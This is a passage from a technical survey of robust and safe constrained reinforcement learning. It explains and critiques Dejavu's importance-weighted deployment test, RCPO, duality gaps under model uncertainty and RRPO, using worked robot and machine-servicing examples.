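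$$J_C(\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C_t\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the existing policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate and $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The kernel does not appear in the weights, because both policies would face the same one. Dejavu can therefore estimate the real cost without a model of the environment.

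The weights can become very large, however. If the existing policy drives fast with probability 0.3 and the candidate with probability 0.39, each fast step multiplies the weight by 1.3, so the weight reaches 190 after 20 fast steps in a row. Dejavu caps the weights, and its guarantee applies only if they never reach the cap. If they do, the estimated cost may be too low. Keeping the candidate close to the existing policy makes this less likely.

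Dejavu then computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost and deploys the candidate only if this bound is within the limit. The bound is valid at every sample size, so the test can stop as soon as there is enough evidence. To cover an unlimited sequence of tests, the method divides a fixed failure probability among them. In the experiments, the total chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

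The amount of data a candidate needs to pass depends on its slack in the real environment. When random variation in the weighted costs is the main difficulty, halving the slack requires about four times as many trajectories. A candidate with no slack cannot be expected to pass at all. Engineers who use Dejavu therefore still have a reason to tighten the limit in simulation, but too small a margin leads to rejected candidates rather than unsafe deployments.

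Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu with 20 seeds on a running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task with hazardous regions and a small frozen lake. They deliberately used optimistic simulators of the real tasks, which were themselves simulated. Dejavu stayed within its permitted failure rate on all three. It earned more than SPiDR, which was also safe but needed its penalty tuned for each task. An older method that tests policies with a fixed amount of data was safe but hardly improved on the first policy.

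CPO earned the most reward, but its deployed policies often exceeded the limit. It trained directly in the deployment environment, so these violations came from training error rather than a change in dynamics. The comparison left out policies trained in simulation without a test or a penalty, so it doesn't show how often the optimistic simulators alone would have led to a violation.

Dejavu's guarantee assumes that trajectories are independent and deployment dynamics stay fixed. If the warehouse floor is dry during the test and becomes wet a month later, the guarantee does not cover the robot's cost on the wet floor.

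## Robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO)

Dejavu works only where a safe policy already runs in the deployment environment. Robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), by Sun and colleagues, needs no deployment data, but the designer must supply an uncertainty set of transition kernels. RCPO combines CPO's trust region with PCPO's projection and evaluates each policy under the worst kernels in that set.

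### Why CPO needs more than a new kernel

The worst kernel in the set depends on the policy, and the worst kernel for the reward usually differs from the worst one for the cost. CPO is therefore hard to make robust just by collecting its trajectories under the worst kernel.

Suppose traffic sends the warehouse robot from its loading bay into either the left or the right aisle. In training, the robot enters each aisle half the time, but the uncertainty set allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 for the left aisle. The robot drives fast with probability 0.6 in the left aisle and 0.5 in the right, and each fast drive incurs a cost of 1. The worst-case kernel for this cost sends the robot left with probability 0.7, so the expected cost is $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.5=0.57$.

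A new policy drives fast with probability 0.5 in the left aisle and 0.7 in the right. The worst kernel now makes the right aisle more likely, and the cost is $0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.7=0.64$. An algorithm that kept the old kernel would predict a cost of 0.56 and, with a limit of 0.6, would accept a policy that violates the robust constraint.

If driving fast also earns a reward, the worst kernel for the reward sends the robot to the aisle where it drives slowly more often. The worst kernel for the cost does the opposite, so one batch of trajectories can't be used for both.

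### The robust performance difference lemma

Let $\underline J(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,P)$ be the worst-case return of a policy, and let $P'$ be the worst kernel for the new policy $\pi'$. Sun and colleagues prove that

$$\underline J(\pi')-\underline J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{P'},\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A^{\pi}_{P'}(s,a)-\frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]}\Big],$$

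where $\epsilon'=\max_s|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A^\pi_{P'}(s,a)]|$. The proof takes two steps. The old policy earns at least its worst-case return under $P'$, so replacing $\underline J(\pi)$ with $J(\pi,P')$ can only make the difference on the left smaller. Both policies then face the same kernel, and the bound from the CPO paper applies.

Maximising this lower bound directly would require knowing $P'$ for every candidate policy, so RCPO replaces $P'$ with the worst kernel for the current policy. The result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound, but Sun and colleagues show that it matches the true change in worst-case return to first order. For small policy changes, the error should therefore shrink faster than the change.

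Their argument treats the worst-case return as differentiable, which can fail if several kernels are equally bad. If the robot drives fast with probability 0.5 in both aisles, every kernel gives a cost of 0.5. Suppose the algorithm freezes the kernel that favours the left aisle, and the new policy drives fast with probability 0.4 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The cost under the frozen kernel is 0.46, but the true worst case is 0.54. Halving the policy change only halves this error. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible slopes at such a point as all mixtures of the gradients under the tied kernels. Robust optimisation can favour these ties. For example, if fast driving earns the same reward in both aisles, the best robust policy drives fast equally often in each.

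### Improve under one kernel, project under another

In RCPO the limit $d$ is a floor on utility, so the worst kernel for the constraint minimises the utility. At iteration $k$, RCPO estimates the worst kernel $P^r_k$ for the reward and the worst kernel $P^u_k$ for the utility, both for the current policy $\pi_k$. It then takes a trust-region step under the reward kernel:

$$\pi_{k+1/2}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}_{P^r_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{r,P^r_k}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

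As in PCPO, the second step moves to the closest policy that satisfies a local approximation of the constraint, but here the approximation uses the utility kernel:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_\pi\ \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{k+1/2})\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(\pi_k,P^u_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}_{P^u_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_{u,P^u_k}^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\ge d.$$

Here $U$ is the utility return and $A_u$ is the utility advantage. Sun and colleagues chose a projection because a direct robust version of CPO may have no solution when the current policy violates the constraint. With finitely many states and actions, both steps are convex problems. For neural networks, RCPO uses the same linear and quadratic approximations as PCPO.

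The published formulas need two corrections. The projection constraint lacks the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, although the paper includes it in the direct robust version of CPO. Without this factor, at $\gamma=0.9$, an update to a policy 1 unit above its floor could satisfy the constraint despite a predicted fall of 10 units. The formula for updating the network's parameters has the sign that suits a cost. If the gradient is that of a utility, as the paper defines it, an update meant to correct a violation lowers the utility further.

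### Searching for the worst kernel

RCPO finds each worst kernel by projected gradient descent. For the reward, one step is

$$P_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal P}\big(P_t-\beta_t\nabla_P J(\pi_k,P_t)\big),$$

with step size $\beta_t$. The gradient for a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ is proportional to $d^{\pi_k}_{P_t}(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)\,V(s')$. Each step therefore shifts probability from next states with high value to those with low value, and it makes the largest changes where the policy goes most often. The projection returns the result to the uncertainty set. A separate search does the same for the utility.

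*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that, for its rectangular sets, a fixed policy has a worst kernel that depends only on the current state and action, so the search for a worst kernel can ignore kernels that change over time.

In the tabular case, Sun and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) to show that the search can find the worst kernel accurately. That paper's algorithm alternates between kernel searches and policy updates. Each search stops at a set precision, which can be loose early in training to save time. Kitamura and colleagues later refuted a different theorem in the paper, which claimed that the policy updates find a near-optimal policy for any compact uncertainty set. Their counterexample uses a set of two kernels that isn't $(s,a)$-rectangular. They also show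 that the property behind the claim does hold for unconstrained problems with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets. The refutation therefore doesn't undermine RCPO's kernel search.

A table of transition probabilities is impractical for a large problem. When there are many discrete states, Sun and colleagues describe the kernel by

$$P(s'\mid s,a)\ \propto\ \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta^\top\phi(s')}{\lambda_{s,a}}\Big),$$

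where $\hat P$ is the nominal kernel and $\phi(s')$ is a list of features of the next state. The parameters $\eta$ determine which next states become more likely, and a smaller $\lambda_{s,a}$ makes the shift stronger. If the set limits the KL divergence from the nominal kernel, the exact worst distribution has this form, with the negative value $-V(s')$ in place of $\eta^\top\phi(s')$. The form still has one $\lambda$ for every state-action pair, so the number of parameters grows with the problem unless a network generates them. For continuous states, Sun and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

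The theorems assume that the search finds kernels whose returns are within $\epsilon$ of the true worst case. Sun and colleagues argue that a large enough network satisfies this assumption. But gradient descent may fail to find the worst kernel even if the network can represent it. A failed search makes a policy look safer than it is, and an engineer cannot measure $\epsilon$ without knowing the true worst case.

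RCPO also needs trajectories of the current policy under both worst kernels. These can come from a simulator with adjustable dynamics, but not from a physical robot or a fixed set of recordings. Most related methods have a similar requirement. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes a procedure that returns the worst-case value of any policy, and calls this assumption standard.

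### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

The paper's main theorem covers one update from a policy that satisfies the robust constraint. With $\underline U(\pi)$ for the worst-case utility, it gives

$$\underline J(\pi_{k+1})-\underline J(\pi_k)\ \ge\ -\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(2L+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},$$

$$\underline U(\pi_{k+1})\ \ge\ d-\epsilon-\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(3L+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_u}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}},\qquad L=\frac{\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

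The terms $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the largest average advantages in any state, as in CPO's bound, but computed under the new policy's worst kernels. $L$ limits how much the advantages can change with the policy. $M$ is the largest ratio between how often the current policy visits a state under one kernel in the set and how often it visits the same state under another. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a state under one kernel and 1% under another, $M$ is at least 10. It equals 1 only if the policy visits each state as often under one kernel as under any other.

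Even with $M=1$, the bounds are very loose. For four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 200. With $\delta=0.0001$, a hundredth of the trust region in CPO's original experiments, the term with $3L$ is

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\times600\times\sqrt{0.00005}\approx42.$$

If rewards and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the return is at most 10, so the theorem does not rule out a utility return of 0 for the new policy, whatever the floor. To reduce this term to 1, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00000006. The term inherited from CPO is only 0.13 if $\epsilon_u=0.1$, so nearly all the slack comes from $L$. Restoring the missing factor in the projection would loosen the bound further, because the same proof would then give $4L$ instead of $3L$.

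Sun and colleagues call the reward inequality a bound on "worst-case reward improvement", but its right side is never positive, so it limits how much the reward can fall in one update and does not guarantee a gain. The proof uses only the small KL divergence between the old and new policies, not RCPO's maximisation of the reward advantage, so the same bound holds for any policy in the trust region.

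A similar objection applies to the constraint. Repeating the reward argument for the utility shows that a trust-region step without any projection can lower the worst-case utility by at most the amount in the reward inequality, with $\epsilon_u$ in place of $\epsilon_r$. For a policy that already satisfies the constraint, this guarantee is stronger than the one in Theorem 4.3, since it has $2L$ instead of $3L$ and no $\epsilon$. The theorem therefore does not show that the projection helps, though it may well do so in practice.

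The paper says that RCPO "ensures constraint satisfaction throughout the training". The theorem shows only that a single sufficiently small update from a safe policy cannot cause an arbitrarily large violation. It also requires a finite number of actions, because $L$ contains $\sqrt{|A|}$. The theorem can therefore cover continuous states but not continuous actions, such as a robot's motor commands.

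Theorem 4.4 covers a policy whose worst-case utility is $b$ below the floor. In the constraint bound, it replaces $\delta$ with

$$\delta+b^2\alpha+bM'\sqrt{\alpha/2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{2h^\top H^{-1}h},$$

where $h$ is the gradient of the utility and $M'$ is an unspecified constant. In the two-parameter example with a violation of 0.3, this raises the value from 0.02 to $0.065+0.15M'$. PCPO's corresponding bound has no term with $M'$. The reward bound in Theorem 4.4 also omits this term, although the lemma behind the theorem includes it.

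### Experiments in small and larger tasks

The experiments give RCPO more support than the theorems do. Sun and colleagues ran each algorithm five times on three small problems, using uncertainty sets that limit the KL divergence from the nominal kernel:

- In the gambler problem, an agent bets on coin tosses until its balance reaches 16 or 0. It earns a reward only at 16.
- In the N-chain problem, an agent moves along 40 nodes. A left move earns reward, a right move earns utility, and the last node gives a large bonus reward. The agent slips in the wrong direction 10% of the time.
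- In Frozen-Lake, an agent crosses a slippery 4-by-4 grid with holes that trap it.

The main comparisons were with PCPO, which trained on the nominal kernel, and robust value iteration, which maximises the worst-case reward and ignores the constraint. The conference version adds comparisons with CUP, which is not robust, and with R3C, the method of Mankowitz and colleagues.

| Problem | Utility floor | Set radius | Methods that met the floor | RCPO's reward |
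|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | 2.5 | 0.1 | RCPO only | Close to robust value iteration |
| N-chain | 6 | 0.15 | All five | Above PCPO and CUP |
| Frozen-Lake | 0.7 | 0.1 | RCPO only | Above PCPO and CUP |

In the gambler problem, RCPO satisfied the constraint throughout training with little loss of reward. R3C's failures there and on Frozen-Lake are the most informative results, because R3C also estimates worst-case values but keeps an ordinary policy update. The difference suggests that RCPO's update matters as well as its evaluation. The N-chain problem tests only whether the reward is robust, because even robust value iteration, which doesn't account for the constraint, satisfied it.

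The larger test was Point-Gather, the apple-and-bomb task from the CPO paper. Gaussian noise perturbed the environment, and the threshold of 0.1 was an upper limit here. RCPO earned much more reward than CPO, PCPO and CUP, and its trained policy met the constraint. CUP violated the constraint so badly that Sun and colleagues left it out of the constraint plot. But random noise is a weaker test than a worst-case kernel, because its effects can partly cancel out. The paper doesn't give the size of the noise or the uncertainty set that RCPO used on this task. It is also hard to tell from one continuous-control task how well the kernel search works at scale.

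### How large the set should be

The radius of the uncertainty set is here the largest KL divergence from the nominal kernel that the set allows. Changing this radius can completely change the best policy, as in the gambler problem.

The nominal coin lands heads with probability 0.6. A KL radius of 0.1 allows this probability to fall to about 0.38, which turns a favourable game into an unfavourable one. Suppose the gambler starts with 8 and wants to reach 16, and ignore discounting and the utility constraint:

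| KL radius | Lowest probability of heads | Worst-case success, betting 1 at a time | Worst-case success, betting all 8 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 72% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 2% | 38% |

With a radius of 0.01, the robust gambler still makes small bets. With a radius of 0.1, the best choice is to bet everything on one toss. If the coin is actually the nominal one, the gambler then succeeds 60% of the time instead of 96%. The best strategy changes at a radius of about 0.02, where the worst coin becomes fair.

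Data can justify a radius when the only problem is estimation error. By a standard (Chernoff) bound, about 37 recorded tosses of one coin are enough for a radius of 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 370 are enough for 0.01. If the coin may change later, the radius has to come from knowledge of the task, as does the margin in constraint tightening.

RCPO's guarantee covers only kernels in the set. The experiments on the three small problems tested policies on the same kind of set that RCPO trained on, so they don't show what happens when the radius is too small. Tangri and Calliess suggest that one could train a policy with the robust method, then use their deployment test on data from the real environment to decide whether to deploy it.

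### The caution that separate worst cases cause

The worst cases for reward and for the constraints may occur in different environments, so RCPO can reject a policy that is safe in every environment in the set and gets more reward in most of them.

In the loading-bay example, suppose a fast drive earns 3 in the left aisle and 1 in the right, still costs 1 in either, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.56. One policy drives fast with probability 0.8 in the left aisle and never in the right. Another drives fast with probability 0.56 in both. Each has a worst-case cost of exactly 0.56:

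| Policy | Worst-case cost | Worst-case reward | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on the left only | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Fast equally in both aisles | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

The second policy solves the robust problem, although the first gets more reward when the robot enters the left aisle more than 44% of the time. The first policy's low worst-case reward comes from a kernel under which the robot rarely goes left. Under that kernel, the policy's cost is 0.24, less than half the limit, but the robust problem still assigns it a cost of 0.56.

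*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes an adversarial environment, and points to alternatives that average over part of the uncertainty set. Averaging is poorly suited to the safety constraint, since a policy could then exceed its cost limit under some kernels. But a designer could average the reward and keep the worst case for the cost. If every probability between 0.3 and 0.7 were equally likely, this approach would select the first policy, which has the higher average reward, and its cost would still stay within the limit throughout the set.

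Another remedy is to restrict the adversary. Kitamura and colleagues describe sets that relax $(s,a)$-rectangularity. In one type, the adversary chooses a few shared factors that affect many transitions. Such a set could represent a floor that is either all wet or all dry.

### Limits on finding the best robust policy

Sun and colleagues bound the effect of each update but do not prove that RCPO converges to the best robust policy. An efficient algorithm with such a guarantee may not exist for the general problem. Kitamura and colleagues show that finding even a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their result covers problems with finite $(s,a)$-rectangular kernel sets where the adversary also chooses from a finite list of cost functions, and they give robust constrained problems as an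 example.

More recent methods have explicit convergence rates, under their own assumptions. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends multiplier-free robust training to costs averaged over an unlimited time, whereas a limit on discounted costs could hide those that arise late. The paper also bounds the number of samples needed, which RCPO's theorems do not.

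## The duality gap under model uncertainty and rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO)

CRPO stores no Lagrange multiplier. In a single known environment, this is mainly a practical choice, since strong duality ensures that some multiplier gives the optimal value. Strong duality can fail when the reward and the constraint have different worst-case transition kernels. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-state example and introduces rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO), a version of CRPO that uses worst-case returns.

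### Where the usual proof fails

As in RCPO, the constraint requires utility to be at least $\rho$. With a single transition kernel, the proof of strong duality relies on the set of occupation measures being convex. Convexity implies that if an agent picks one of two policies at random before each episode, some memoryless policy earns the same reward and utility as this random choice.

An uncertainty set disrupts this argument in two ways. First, the worst kernel can change with the policy, so the occupation measures of different policies may come from different kernels. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) write in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that they expected a zero duality gap until they found an example in which the worst-case occupation measures do not form a convex set. Second, the worst kernels for reward and utility can differ. When they do, each policy has two relevant occupation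 measures, and a memoryless policy that matches the random choice under one kernel may not match it under the other.

The example found by Wang and colleagues invalidates a step in the proof but does not prove that a duality gap exists, since strong duality might still hold for another reason. Ma and colleagues settle the question by calculating the primal and dual optimal values.

The Lagrangian is also harder to maximise when its two terms have different worst-case kernels. If both terms used the same kernel, each value of $\lambda$ would give an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Ganguly and colleagues point out that, because the kernels differ, robust value iteration cannot find the best policy even for a fixed $\lambda$.

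### A machine that needs servicing

The counterexample can describe a machine that is either working or in service. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at work and a utility of 1 for each step in service. At work, it can carry on or request service. A request succeeds with probability $q$, and after one step in service the machine returns to work. The operator knows only that $q$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. (Ma and colleagues use $p=1-q$, the probability of staying at work after a request.)

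If the machine requests service with probability $x$ at each working step and $\gamma=0.5$, its returns are

$$J=\frac{4}{2+xq},\qquad U=\frac{2xq}{2+xq}.$$

The reward and utility values always add up to 2, because the machine earns either a reward or a utility of 1 at every step. For any fixed $q$, the trade-off between them is therefore a straight line, and there is no duality gap.

Successful requests interrupt work, so the worst case for the reward is $q=0.75$. The worst case for the utility is $q=0.25$, which gives

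$$\underline J(x)=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad \underline U(x)=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

| Probability of requesting service | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.827 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.677 |

The middle policy falls below the straight line between the other two. Strong duality requires the best reward to be a concave function of the floor, but here it is convex.

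Suppose the floor is $\rho=0.1$. The machine must request service with probability at least $8/19\approx0.421$, so the best worst-case reward is $19/11\approx1.727$. The dual problem uses the Lagrangian

$$\underline J(x)+\lambda\,(\underline U(x)-0.1).$$

For every $\lambda$, one of the two extreme policies maximises the Lagrangian. Never requesting service gives $2-0.1\lambda$, and always requesting it gives about $1.455+0.122\lambda$. The larger of these values is lowest at $\lambda=27/11\approx2.45$, where both are about 1.755. The primal optimum is about 1.727, so the duality gap is exactly $3/110\approx0.027$.

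This gap exists even though Slater's condition holds, since always requesting service gives a utility well above the floor. The gap comes entirely from the difference between the two kernels, because neither worst case depends on $x$.

The best feasible policy does not maximise the Lagrangian for any multiplier. It meets the floor exactly, so its Lagrangian value is always 1.727. An algorithm that fully maximises the Lagrangian would return a policy that never requests service if $\lambda$ is low and one that always requests it if $\lambda$ is high. Never requesting service violates the constraint, and always requesting it earns 16% less than the best feasible policy. In the warehouse with one kernel, however, the correct multiplier made the optimal coin toss as good as the alternatives.

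### The published figure of 21/22

The values for $\rho=0.1$ were recalculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in it. With the same discount factor and range of probabilities, Ma and colleagues set $\rho=1$ and report a gap of $21/22\approx0.95$. But no policy has a worst-case utility above $2/9$, so none can meet the floor of 1. The formula for the best policy would require the machine to request service with probability 8.

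The two optimal values behind the published figure are also inconsistent. At $\rho=1$, the formulas give 0.5 for the constrained problem and about $-0.45$ for the dual, but the dual value can never be lower than the constrained problem's value.

For floors that some policy can meet, the same formulas give a gap of

$$\frac{3\rho\,(2-9\rho)}{11\,(1+\rho)}.$$

This is positive for every $\rho$ strictly between 0 and $2/9$, so the claim that strong duality can fail is correct. But at these settings the gap never exceeds about 0.027, less than 2% of the best reward. A wider range of kernels can make it larger. With $q$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, $\gamma=0.99$ and a floor of half the highest achievable worst-case utility, the gap is about 9% of the best reward.

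### One coin toss per episode

The machine can close the gap by randomising once per episode instead of at every step. Suppose that before each episode it decides with probability 0.45 to request service at every working step, and otherwise never to request it. The worst-case utility is $0.45\times2/9=0.1$, and the worst-case reward is

$$0.55\times2+0.45\times\frac{16}{11}\approx1.755,$$

which is exactly the dual value. No memoryless policy can do this. One that requests service with probability 0.373 has the same worst-case reward, but its worst-case utility is only 0.089.

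Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, use this kind of randomisation to recover strong duality. Their policy space consists of mixtures of deterministic policies, where the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. They define a mixture's value as the average of its policies' worst-case values. This makes both reward and utility linear in the mixing probabilities, so strong duality holds under Slater's condition.

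This definition lets the adversary choose a kernel after seeing which policy the agent drew, so the value can be more pessimistic than the worst case over kernels that stay the same whatever the draw. In the loading-bay example, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin between two policies. One drives fast with probability 0.8 in the left aisle and never in the right, and the other does the reverse. Each has a worst-case cost of 0.56, so the mixture also has a cost of 0.56 under this definition. But for any fixed probability of entering the left aisle, the mixture's average cost is 0.4. The difference disappears for the machine, because the kernel has no effect on a policy that never requests service.

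Ma and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues change the problem, because the classical definition allows randomisation at every step. The change can matter in practice, since a machine that tosses the coin once per episode gets no service in 55% of its episodes, even though its average meets the floor. Ganguly and colleagues add that the mixture grows during training, because it contains every policy learned so far.

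### When both worst cases agree

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues treats training as a repeated game. In each round, one player finds the best policy for the current multipliers, and the other adjusts the multipliers using all the policies found so far. The output is an equal mixture of these policies. (The printed Lagrangian has the sign for an upper limit on cost, although the problem sets a floor on utility.)

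Finding the best policy for given multipliers is the difficult part. Dynamic programming normally improves a policy greedily, by picking the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that no update rule of the usual kind can both allow this greedy choice and converge to the correct combination of worst-case values for every policy.

They avoid the problem for one uncertainty set, R-contamination, in which an adversary may choose the next state with probability $\beta$ at each step. They also assume a fail state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no reward or utility. Sending the agent there is the worst outcome for both returns, so the same kernel is worst for both. Each worst-case return then equals an ordinary return with discount factor $\gamma(1-\beta)$ instead of $\gamma$.

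The robust problem therefore becomes an ordinary CMDP with a shorter horizon and has no duality gap, even for memoryless policies. This simplification would not work if the constraint were a cost limit and the fail state stayed the same, because zero is the best possible cost.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car, with constraints on slow driving and on driving near the edge of the track. They trained with discount factors of 0.95 (no robustness), 0.925 and 0.90, and evaluated all policies at 0.95. Each final mixture contained 25 policies. When they changed the car's power, inertia, braking or steering, the policies trained with lower discount factors satisfied the constraints more often. Under some steering changes, they also earned more reward. The results are averages over three seeds.

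### A multiplier without strong duality

Wang and colleagues keep the multiplier and use memoryless policies. At each iteration, their algorithm updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{[0,\Lambda]}\Big(\lambda_t+\eta_t\big(\rho-\underline U(\pi_t)\big)-\eta_t b_t\lambda_t\Big)$$

and then moves the policy along the gradient of $\underline J+\lambda_{t+1}\underline U$. The projection keeps the multiplier between 0 and an upper bound $\Lambda$. The step size is $\eta_t$, and $b_t$ is a small positive number that shrinks during training.

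The policy update uses the true gradients of the worst-case returns, unlike the earlier methods of Russel et al. and Mankowitz et al. If these gradients change smoothly, the algorithm takes a number of iterations proportional to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point, where further updates would barely change the policy or the multiplier. The policy there violates the constraint by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the multiplier is not at its upper bound. Raising the bound makes the multiplier less likely to reach it but increases the number of iterations.

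Ma and colleagues describe this method as assuming strong duality, but Wang and colleagues say that strong duality may not hold, and they claim convergence to a stationary point, not to the best policy. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a duality gap does not by itself rule out global convergence of a primal-dual method.

The machine shows why. Its best feasible policy, with $x=8/19$, is a stationary point of the Lagrangian at $\lambda\approx2.48$, but it is a local minimum, so gradient ascent steps push the policy away from it. Without the term $b_t\lambda_t$, small updates would spiral outwards.

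With that term, if the multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts much faster than the policy, it settles near the current utility shortfall divided by $b_t$, and the method behaves like a penalty on the shortfall. For $b_t=0.001$, the method has a stable equilibrium with utility about 0.0025 below the floor, and this shortfall vanishes as $b_t$ shrinks. A primal-dual method can therefore reach the best memoryless policy despite the duality gap, although this calculation does not show that it always will.

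Wang and colleagues also developed a version that learns from samples for contamination uncertainty sets. It estimates the worst case by combining the value of the observed next state with the lowest value of any state, so it needs data only from the nominal environment. It replaces the minimum, which is not differentiable everywhere, with a smooth approximation.

In randomly generated MDPs, an 8-by-8 Frozen-Lake grid and a small taxi task, the algorithm met the worst-case floors at contamination levels of 0.2 and 0.3, while an ordinary primal-dual method did not. A method that evaluated the worst case but improved the policy with ordinary gradients also met the floors, though it earned less reward. The utilities in these tasks were largely random numbers, so the experiments test the optimisation rather than any realistic safety requirement.

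### How RRPO chooses its steps

RRPO avoids the multiplier by adapting CRPO's switching rule to worst-case returns. It also stores a threshold $d_0$, the worst-case reward of the best acceptable policy so far. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,d_0}\ d_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad \underline J(\pi)\ge d_0,\quad \underline U_i(\pi)\ge d_i\ \text{ for every constraint } i.$$

At each iteration, RRPO estimates the worst-case reward and utilities of the current policy. With tolerance $\tau$, there are three cases:

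- If the reward is at least $d_0-\tau$ and every utility is at least $d_i-\tau$, RRPO saves the policy as its output and updates $d_0$ to the policy's reward.
- If any utility is below $d_i-\tau$, it takes a step that raises that utility.
- If the utilities pass but the reward is below $d_0-\tau$, it takes a step that raises the reward.

Taken literally, the published algorithm saves a policy without changing it, so RRPO would save the same policy again at every later iteration. The convergence proof instead counts a reward step whenever the policy passes, as in CRPO. The proof also requires that $d_0$ never fall, so RRPO should replace the saved policy only when the new one has a higher reward. On this reading, RRPO takes the same steps as a robust version of CRPO and differs only in which policy it returns.

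The warehouse example shows the effect this difference can have. Suppose the shortcut takes 20 to 25 steps in the forklift zone, the limit is 10 and the tolerance is 1. With the earlier step size of 0.1, a robot that starts with a 50% chance of taking the shortcut has a worst-case cost of 12.5 and fails the check. One cost step lowers that chance to 7.6%. Five reward steps then raise it to 37.8%, and the next reward step pushes the worst-case cost over the limit again.

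Six policies pass the check during this cycle. Picking one of them at random, as CRPO does, gives an average of 6.81 parcels delivered. RRPO returns the last of the six, which delivers 7.51. This is close to the 7.6 delivered by the best policy that meets the limit in the worst case.

When the estimates are noisy, however, keeping the best result favours policies whose rewards the algorithm has overestimated, and an unsafe policy can become the output if it passes the check just once.

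### Evaluating the worst case from ordinary data

RRPO treats robust evaluation as a separate component, so a designer can choose a method that suits the uncertainty set. In the gridworld and Mountain Car experiments, Ma and colleagues let the vector of next-state probabilities move by a distance of at most $\beta$ from the nominal one. The worst expected value of the next state is then

$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-\beta\,\|V-\bar V\|_2,$$

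where $\bar V$ is the average value over all states. The second term is large when some states are much better than others, because a shift in probability then does more harm.

For example, with two states of values 10 and 4, the distance $\|V-\bar V\|_2$ is 4.24. A radius of 0.1 lowers the expected value by 0.42, the same as moving about 7% of the probability from the better state to the worse one.

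The agent can therefore estimate the worst case from transitions in the nominal environment, whereas RCPO needs trajectories under each worst kernel. But the formula does not require the shifted probabilities to stay between 0 and 1. In an environment with deterministic moves, it can subtract probability from states that the agent had no chance of reaching. The resulting estimate is more cautious than the true worst case.

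RRPO then uses the resulting action-values in the same policy update as CRPO.

### The corrected convergence theorem

Theorem 4.5 in the paper bounds the loss of reward and the constraint violation. It assumes that robust evaluation is accurate and that every policy, under its worst kernel, visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The bounds depend on the diameter $c$ of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the set for any state-action pair.

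With a step size and evaluation error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the output policy after $T$ iterations satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[\underline J(\pi^*)-\underline J(\pi_{\text{out}})\big]\le O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right)+\frac{4\ell c}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \max_i\big(d_i-\underline U_i(\pi_{\text{out}})\big)\le\tau.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how strongly a change in the kernel affects the share of time a policy spends in each state. The tolerance $\tau$ must be larger than an expression of the same form, so the permitted violation also contains a term proportional to $c$. Further training reduces the $1/\sqrt T$ term but not the term in $c$.

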